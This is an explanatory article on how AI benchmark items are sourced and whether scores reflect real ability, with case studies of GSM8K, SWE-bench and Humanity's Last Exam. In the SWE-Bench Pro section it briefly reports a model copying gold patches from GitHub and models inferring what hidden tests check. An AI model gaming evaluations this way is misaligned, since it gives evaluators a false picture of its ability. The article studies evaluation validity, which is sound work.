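# Where AI benchmark items come from, and whether scores show real ability

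## What is a benchmark score meant to show?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers run several AI models on the same items and compare the scores. Many benchmarks test large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks, scores influence where money and engineering effort go, and regulators increasingly rely on them.

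A benchmark score serves as evidence of a wider ability, since hardly anyone who reads it cares about the particular items. A hospital wants to know whether a model gives sound medical information, and a software firm wants to know whether it can write working code. The quality of that evidence depends heavily on where the items came from. Benchmark builders mostly reuse existing material, ask experts to write items, or collect them from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

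### One arithmetic item, from question to claim

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and the model has to work out how many dollars he spent. The popsicles come to $5 and the ice cream bars to $2, so the answer is 7.

GSM8K is meant to measure more than simple arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) present it as a way to probe the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. They say the difficulty lies in interpreting a question properly and then reasoning through the steps. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), describes the ability GSM8K targets as multi-step mathematical reasoning.

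As a proxy for this ability, models answer short word problems in free text. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues expected a bright middle-school pupil to be able to solve them all. They set aside about 7,500 problems for training models and kept the other 1,319 for testing.

Every item has an answer key, or ground truth, used to mark a response right or wrong. For the item about Peter's shopping, the key is a short written solution that ends in 7. A program extracts the final answer from the model's response and awards the point if it matches the final answer in the key. The working doesn't count toward the score, although Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. Bean and colleagues found exact matching of this kind, alone or alongside other metrics, in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

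The published score is the percentage of test items the model got right. In 2021 a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 20.6% after training on GSM8K, but only 5.2% when it had to answer without writing out its steps. Cobbe and colleagues roughly extrapolated from results like these that a model trained only this way would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80%. Better methods have since made that estimate obsolete. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 94.85% across 16 leading models of 2025.

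The last step is a claim about the model's ability. *ChatGLM* (2024), the technical report on a family of Chinese language models, lists scores on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, and concludes that the "base capacity" of GLM-4 approaches that of two leading American models. Peter's $7 is now a small part of the basis for a claim about what a model can do in general.

### Performance, capacity and construct validity

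A model's performance is its score on particular items under particular test conditions, such as 94.85% on GSM8K. Its capacity is the underlying ability that people take the score to show, which should also appear on new items and in other settings. "These models can reason mathematically" is a claim about capacity.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to assess traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains it through two kinds of generalization. The first is from the items in the test to more items of the same kind, and ordinary statistics can estimate its uncertainty. For example, a score of 95% on 1,319 arithmetic problems has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The second is from the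 items to the ability itself, and so to different wordings, other formats and real use. Adding items shrinks the margin of error but doesn't show that arithmetic problems are a good measure of reasoning.

On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one claim well and another badly. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but are more doubtful when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

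Even an easy item draws on several abilities. To earn the point for Peter's shopping, a model must understand the text, choose the right operations, multiply decimals and state the result in a form that the grading program accepts. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic errors on their scores. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, which runs many models through shared tests, had models do the arithmetic themselves. GSM8K scores from the two set-ups therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

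### When the score and the capacity come apart

A model can score highly on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found an extreme case while testing seven models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. In the multiple-choice version they prepared, the correct answer was option A in all 500 items they selected, so a program that always answered A would have scored 100%. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, scored between 99.6% and 100%, depending on the prompt.

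Manik and Wang then shuffled the options, changed the prompt and limited every reply to 256 tokens (word fragments). The model's score fell to between 0.6% and 10%, whereas always choosing A would have scored 23.8%. A score so far below a fixed guess suggests another problem, perhaps that replies were cut off at the limit, so the second score is also poor evidence about truthfulness.

The position of the answer was a shortcut, which is a feature that lets a model predict the correct answer in the benchmark without having the ability being tested. Item writers can leave behind subtler shortcuts, for instance in the wording of the wrong options.

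Contamination also raises scores. It happens when a model has seen the items, their answers or close equivalents before or during the test, so it may recall that Peter paid 7 without working anything out. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores over the years, though Cheng and colleagues found that the 16 models they tested did just as well on new versions of the problems.

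The opposite error is a low score from a model that has the ability. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, studied model responses from the HELM leaderboard, where the grading program had accepted $7 as the answer to the question about Peter's shopping but rejected $7.00, although the question gives prices to the cent. They judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions to be invalid, nearly all because of faulty grading. Revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, from third from the bottom to second place on GSM8K.

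Phi-4-Reasoning, which looked flawless on TruthfulQA, had similar trouble on GSM8K. It scored between 0.8% and 4.2% because 96% to 98% of its replies contained no final answer that the program could extract. When Manik and Wang searched the whole reply for a likely answer, the model scored roughly 45% to 51%. They still count the lower scores as evidence of a real defect, since a business that builds on the model needs answers in a usable form. That is fair, but the defect is in how the model presents answers, and it doesn't show that the model can't do grade-school arithmetic.

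Faulty items also make scores near the top hard to interpret. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, put the share of flawed GSM8K items at about 5%, roughly the share that leading models were getting wrong. Some companies stopped reporting GSM8K scores, but the flawed items did not explain every remaining error. When Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the bad items in a sample, leading models still made mistakes on elementary word problems.

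### Where items come from, and who fixes the answers

The three main sources differ in cost and scale. Existing material includes school and professional exams, older benchmarks, public text and code. In expert curation, people with specialist knowledge write, select or check the items. Crowdsourcing collects items or labels from many people, usually without specialist training, through an open call or a paid platform. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of tests of language understanding, reports that groups of experts wrote many of the earlier benchmarks, which were often small. It adds that crowd platforms made much larger ones possible, but that builders then had to consider how hard to make the task, which workers to admit and how to check the results.

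A benchmark item and its correct answer can come from different sources. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that people construct every ground truth, distinguishes answers based on direct measurement, expert interpretation, crowd consensus or synthetic data. A builder could take questions from an old exam and have crowdworkers label them, or have crowdworkers write the questions and experts decide the answers.

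Cobbe and colleagues hired freelancers on Upwork to write the first thousand problems in GSM8K, then worked with Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to produce the rest. They also gave the writers seed questions generated by GPT-3, which the writers could use unchanged, alter or ignore. Some of the problems attributed to humans may therefore have begun as machine text.

Each writer also supplied a solution, and a worker who had not written the problem then solved it from scratch. If their final answers differed, the team fixed or discarded the problem. In a further check on a smaller set, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. The answer key for Peter's item therefore rests on agreement between paid workers, though in this case anyone can check the arithmetic.

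People who build a benchmark from existing items also adopt an earlier group's decisions about which answers are correct. GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, combines the original questions and answers with wrong options taken from 60 language models' incorrect answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces several wrong answer keys in GSM-MC back to GSM8K. In one item about a woman eating apples, the correct answer, 240, is not among the options.

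### The sources of 445 benchmarks

The broadest count of these practices comes from a review that Bean and colleagues published in November 2025. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened these down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that tested the capabilities of language models, reported results, used only text or images, and introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

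In a trial on 50 papers, the automatic screening wrongly excluded one of the nine that belonged in the review. The count excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

For each paper one reviewer filled in a questionnaire on the ability the benchmark targeted, the task, the metric and the claims. A second reviewer then mapped the responses onto a shorter list of options for the statistics. One question concerned the source of the items, and reviewers could choose several answers, so the shares overlap:

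| Source of items | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| New items made by hand | 43.3% |
| Earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Human exams and other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Language models | 31.2% |

Only 33.6% of the 445 benchmarks took their items from a single source. The most common single source was earlier benchmarks, which were the only source for 7.7% of the 445.

The review calls the largest group "handcrafted", meaning new items that a benchmark's builders made by hand. The builders are not necessarily experts in the subject, so someone who builds a medical benchmark may not be a doctor. The share for language models shows that machine generation is now a fourth major source, and builders often combine it with the other three.

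These percentages are reported to one decimal place, but they are less exact than that. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement on the source of items was 0.56 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, even with partly overlapping answers counted as agreement. The review also describes the 38.2% in two ways. In the results section it covers exams and other existing sources, but in the recommendations it covers earlier benchmarks and exams together. The second description cannot be right if earlier benchmarks alone account for 42.6%.

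Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity, meaning that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Some authors pointed to the use of real programming tasks, and others argued that their design captured what users want. The reviewers recorded only whether authors made such a case, not whether it succeeded, and their agreement was lower here, at 0.31. Comparisons with other benchmarks of similar abilities appeared in 35.2% of the papers, and a human baseline in 32.4%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

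## What happens when items are taken from existing datasets, exams and code repositories?

A benchmark builder who reuses existing material gets thousands of items with little effort, and usually somebody has already worked out the answers. Exam questions often come with the scores of people who sat the exam. A bug report from a working software project describes a problem that somebody needed to solve. But examiners and programmers made this material for other purposes, and much of it is public, so it may be in models' training data.

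### Exam questions and convenience sampling

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), one of the best-known tests of general knowledge, consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions that university students collected from free online sources (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Some were practice questions for the US medical licensing exam or the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. Others came from undergraduate courses.

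The exams supplied human scores for comparison. People at the 95th percentile of the medical licensing exam get around 87% right. Hendrycks and colleagues combined such figures, with educated guesses for exams that had none, to estimate expert-level accuracy across all of MMLU at 89.8%. The estimate isn't based on experts taking MMLU itself. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU and the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while random guessing gives 25%.

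Convenience sampling means choosing items because they are easy to get. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the 445 benchmarks in their review relied on it entirely, and another 27.0% in part. Items chosen this way may differ systematically from the tasks the score is supposed to represent.

One example is AIME, a mathematics competition for US school pupils. It doesn't allow calculators, so the people who set it choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could therefore solve every AIME problem and still fail on problems of the same kind with larger numbers. Adding problems from past AIME exams wouldn't reveal this weakness, because they also use convenient numbers.

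Exams also seldom include the same question in several wordings. Language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing, and a benchmark made only of exam questions can miss this.

Hendrycks and colleagues considered whether GPT-3 had memorised their questions. They reasoned that if it had, it should be more accurate in subjects where it rated the question text as highly probable. Instead, its accuracy tended to be lower in those subjects, with a correlation of −0.43 when the model saw no example questions first and −0.56 when it did. They also noted that most questions came from documents or websites that kept the answers on a separate page. But their check compared only subject averages, so it could have missed memorised questions within a subject. It also does not cover models trained after MMLU went online.

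### A few datasets, used again and again

Researchers also borrow whole datasets from one another. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, using Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. They grouped papers from 2015 to 2020 by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. For half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved data created for a different task. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset made for that task.

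In more than half of the communities, researchers used borrowed datasets more than datasets made for the task at hand, even though at least 62.5% of the different datasets in use were made for that task.

Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. In the median community, the coefficient reached 0.60 by 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each community, Koch and colleagues estimated that it rose by about 0.11 over the period. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

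The pattern was weaker in language research, where the median community borrowed only 27.4% of the time and concentration rose less. The figures also predate today's chatbots and include datasets for training as well as testing, so they are a poor guide to current language benchmarks. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that shared datasets let researchers compare results, and that few institutions can afford to build a large one. But a flaw in one popular dataset affects many results at once.

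### How a bug fix becomes a benchmark item

SWE-bench, a widely shared benchmark, tests whether models can repair real software. Its items come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Many pull requests also include tests, short programs that check whether the new code works.

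Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into items in three steps:

1. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the Python programming language.
2. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.
3. They ran the new tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test failed before and passed after. They also dropped any that caused installation or runtime errors.

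This left 2,294 items, and nobody had to write a question or an answer key.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests or the programmer's own fix, called the gold patch. Once the model has changed the code, a program runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the model has resolved the issue. The second set already passed on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything else. An item counts as solved only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items.

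A set of tests therefore determines whether a solution is correct. Jimenez and colleagues considered this an advantage because tests can accept a solution that differs from the gold patch. But programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that isn't included in the issue.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they had missed something. The programmers decided to retire the setting, and their test passes only if the code displays a warning in their exact words. A model that sees only the user's question has almost no chance of producing that wording.

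### The review behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI, working with the makers of SWE-bench, hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how unclear its description was and for how far its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either, or reported another major fault.

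The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, many of them for both. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems, which left about 540. It selected 500 of these, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, partly because the new set contained a larger share of easy problems. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which is good evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that the original benchmark had underestimated models' abilities.

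The review also narrowed what the benchmark measured. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that the reviewers estimated an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. Nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

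Brand and Denain think the selection process favoured small tasks. Pull requests that come with tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs, and the reviewers removed problems with vague descriptions, even though working engineers routinely deal with such problems. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore stronger evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects than that it can do software engineering in general.

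Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 problems were still faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had material flaws in the tests or the description.

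OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, which is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. It did not audit the other 362. Few of those are likely to have tests that reject correct fixes, since o3 passed them reliably. They may well have tests that are too weak to catch a wrong fix, but auditing problems that a model struggles with is a poor way to find weak tests.

Even 16.4% makes a large difference when scores are high. If all 82 problems had been impossible, the maximum score would have been 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

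The most common flaw, in about 49 of the 138 problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution, even when others work just as well. OpenAI called these narrow tests. In one example, a user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for its diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made the change wrote a new function named "get_annotation", and the test file loads that function by name. If a model solves the problem but gives its function a different name, the test file crashes and the model fails, even though the required name doesn't appear in the issue.

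About 26 problems had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. In sympy, a mathematics library, one pull request fixed three issues with the same function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing solution to a certain kind of equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven or so problems had other flaws.

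Some items also cause technical problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the group runs only 484 of the 500 items because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers, and OpenAI used 477 to test GPT-5. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Signs that models had seen the fixes

OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django problem, require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that Django may have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model had used information about Django's later history to infer what the hidden tests would check.

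To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, giving it 15 turns to try different approaches. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one Django problem from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and fix from its ID alone.

These models had clearly seen some of the items in training. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, but another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so this evidence doesn't show how much the exposure raised scores.

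Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect by disguising the software projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The familiar Django name "QuerySet", for example, could become "LedgerSuite". The scores of four models fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, with GPT-5.4-mini dropping from 46.8% to 35.6%. The largest fall was for a model that Chen and colleagues tested only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage, so it probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark.

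Renaming lowered scores more than the other three changes did. But odd names could make any code harder to follow, whether or not a model has seen it before, so Chen and colleagues also disguised 110 problems that dated from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model's score was 17.27% with or without the disguise, which supports the view that the earlier drop came from lost familiarity. However, this was a test of one model that solved only about 19 of the problems, too few to rule out a modest effect of the names themselves.

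### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Weak tests raise scores by letting faulty code through. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write more tests for SWE-bench Verified, and rechecked 11,041 fixes from the 30 highest-ranked systems. All of these fixes had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

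One of the weak tests checked how Django passes a password to a database program, which accepts it only as text. The test used only passwords that were already text, so twenty-five fixes passed even though they left out the step that converts other values, such as numbers, to text. They failed once Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that wasn't text.

The 19.78% is only as reliable as the new tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this field, notes that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because they depended on details of the gold patch. Some unfair tests may remain. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found lower rates. In one, 12.75% of the fixes by a single system on the original SWE-bench were wrong but passed. In another, an average of 7.8% of passing fixes by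 three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong.

Some errors therefore raise scores on SWE-bench Verified and others lower them. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because they affect different problems and affect some systems more than others.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its 80.3%

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both contamination and unfair tests in *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Of its 1,865 problems, 731 are public and come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. They kept another 858 problems secret and took the remaining 276 from private code bought from startups.

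People also rewrote the descriptions, listed the requirements and, where necessary, gave the function names the tests use. In principle this prevents failures like the one in pylint. The tasks are also larger, with gold patches averaging 107 lines of code across four files.

Models did far worse on private code from startups than on public code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems but only 15.7% of the private ones. Contamination of the public set could explain some of this gap, but Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of business software. The scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

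In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), after auditing the 731 public tasks. By then, the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

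An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these in depth, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the total. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each suspicious task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

In one broken task, the description shows one space at the start of a line in a table of contents, but the hidden test requires two. According to OpenAI, such mismatches arise because programmers wrote the issues, code and tests to collaborate with one another, often over long discussions. The pieces don't always fit together as a self-contained exam question.

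A model can score 80.3% even if about 30% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks can still be passed. OpenAI also counts a task as broken when its tests have low coverage, meaning that they check too little of the requested feature. An incomplete fix can pass these tests and add to the model's score.

Low coverage can't explain the whole 80.3%, however. That score means about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every one of those failures fell on a broken task, the model must still have passed many other broken tasks:

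| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken tasks the model must have passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with low coverage as the main fault | about 30 | about 69 |
| Passes on broken tasks still to explain, at least | about 26 | about 36 |

Several factors probably explain the rest. The engineers often found more than one fault in a task, so low coverage probably affects more tasks than the table shows. A model can also pass an overly strict test if it happens to make the same choices as the original programmer, infers them from the surrounding code, or reproduces the fix from its training data.

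A model with internet access can also look up the fix. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that one leading model had copied the gold patch from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to GitHub, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. It isn't known whether the model that scored 80.3% in OpenAI's account did anything similar.

Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They therefore changed or removed 66% of the original set, but that doesn't mean models had been graded wrongly on all of those tasks. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, for instance to stop a program from running thousands of irrelevant tests. When the team changed a task's description, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone.

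Some repairs clearly changed the results. Among 27 tasks whose descriptions were corrected, there were 18 that no system tested earlier had solved. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15. On the full set of 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four (99.4%).

The projects and their fixes are still public and older than the models, so a score of 99.4% may partly reflect memorization. The best systems' scores on the full set are also now too close together to rank them.

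Jimenez and colleagues had expected their method to supply new items with minimal human effort, but checking the reported faults in SWE-Bench Pro took 23 engineers 404 hours. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write coding tasks specifically for testing models, as specialists do for the private tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work.

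## What do experts add when they write and check the items?

Specialists can write questions that appear in no existing exam and that few people outside their field could answer. Benchmark builders can also keep these questions unpublished to limit contamination. They want new, difficult questions because leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, the test drawn from student exams. But the harder a question is, the fewer people can check its answer.

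### GPQA and the gap between experts and outsiders

GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A") is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers filtered them in several stages. A builder can check whether questions are Google-proof by giving them to capable people from outside the field and letting them use the web. *AI Model Evaluations*, an overview from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that skilled non-experts with web access scored 34% and people with PhDs scored 65%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the non-experts did only a little better than chance.

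That 31-point gap is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge and not just skill at searching. The 65% is harder to interpret because when an expert's answer differs from the key, either may be wrong, and the score doesn't show which. A model that scores 80% has matched the key more often than those experts did, but some of the experts' "errors" may have been correct.

Companies often report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions from the full set. With so few questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a three-point lead over another model may be due to chance.

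### An open call with prizes

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is larger and much broader, with 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, ran the project and released the questions in early 2025. They and the contributors describe its construction in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

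The organisers issued an open call for questions, with $500,000 in prizes. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and for most questions this was the only reward. The prizes come to $200 per public question, not counting the cost of reviewing and auditing.

Contributors had to supply a question, a short answer, a full explanation of the solution, and their name and institution. The question had to be original, have one clear answer and be hard to look up. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer. One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird's tail muscles. Few people could answer that from memory or check someone else's answer.

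Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on several leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more for questions without images. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

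Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved the best questions. About 6,000 candidates remained at one stage, and the organisers chose the public set and a private set from these. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably been trained on the public ones.

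Many questions were so specialised that the HLE team asked reviewers only to judge whether each one followed the guidelines, not to verify the whole solution. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. At this stage, the answer key depended mainly on the word of the question writers, who had a financial reason to want their questions accepted.

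An open call also lets the people who respond choose many of the topics. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, partly because the organisers wanted to emphasise it, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. A model that went from 50% to 100% in mathematics and improved at nothing else would gain about 20 points overall. The HLE team caution that even a very high score would not by itself show that a model can do research, because every question has a known, closed answer.

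### Why the filter also selects wrong answer keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail is an effective way to make a hard test, but it also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them are marked wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have wrong answer keys. The models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so the filter removes those 760 and leaves 190. The models never match the wrong keys on the other 50, so those all stay in. Of the 240 questions left, 50 (about 21%) have wrong keys, so filtering has roughly quadrupled the error rate without adding any new errors.

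If e is the original share of wrong keys and p is the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p)).

The error rate therefore goes up as the models used for filtering get better. With the same 1,000 submissions:

| Sound questions the models answer correctly | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Wrong keys as a share of the surviving set |
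|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34.5% |
| 96% | 38 | 50 | 56.8% |

The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong key, but they sometimes will, by guessing or by making the same mistake as the writer. If they matched 20% of the wrong keys in the example, 40 wrong keys would survive and the error rate would be 17.4%, still more than three times the original rate.

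Human review after the filter can bring the rate down again, but to get back to 5% in the example, reviewers would have to find 40 of the 50 wrong keys without rejecting any sound questions. Reviewers who spend only a few minutes on each question and don't work through the solution are unlikely to do that.

HLE's figures are close to those in the example. About 81% of the 70,000 logged attempts failed the filter. If 2.9% of the attempts had wrong keys and the models matched none of them, wrong keys would make up about 15.4% of the 13,000 questions that passed, which matches the rate of expert disagreement that the HLE team later estimated for the public set. The comparison is rough because contributors could revise and resubmit a question, so the 70,000 attempts may represent far fewer distinct questions. Still, even careful contributors could have produced a benchmark with many disputed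 answers.

Revision may also have added errors. The organisers encouraged contributors to change a question, for instance by adding options, if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. This is a sensible way to prevent lucky guesses, but a contributor who keeps editing a question until every model fails may make it ambiguous, and the filter can't distinguish an ambiguous question from a difficult one.

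The same problem can arise when builders refresh an older test. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis uses a hard subset of 40, leaving out the 30 problems that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. This keeps scores from bunching near the top. But a problem with a wrong answer key would almost certainly remain in the subset, so if four of the original 70 had wrong keys, the error rate would rise from 5.7% to 10%.

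The filter also affects comparisons between models. In the HLE team's tests, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, but both had been used to select the questions, so their scores were bound to be low. They scored above zero largely because models don't give the same answer every time. GPT-5, which came out later and wasn't used in the selection, scored 25.3%. The difference reflects both real progress and the way the questions were chosen.

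### The dispute over HLE's chemistry and biology answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. One of its agents looked for published evidence on each answer, and independent specialists also took part. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers (29% by FutureHouse's count) and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on how one read the question. FutureHouse blamed the contradicted answers on the rule that models had to fail every question.

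The HLE team responded with its own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts checked each question, and the question's author could respond to objections. The experts disagreed with the official answer to about 18% of the questions. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when the team counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to. The team concluded that much of the gap between the 18% and FutureHouse's figure came from relying on too few reviewers.

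They had some evidence for this. In several cases one reviewer knew of an important fact or a decades-old paper that the others had missed, and it showed that the official answer was right. A single objection is therefore a poor reason to discard a specialised question. But letting authors reply could lead reviewers to keep a question whose official answer is wrong, since the author usually knows the topic best and has an interest in defending the answer.

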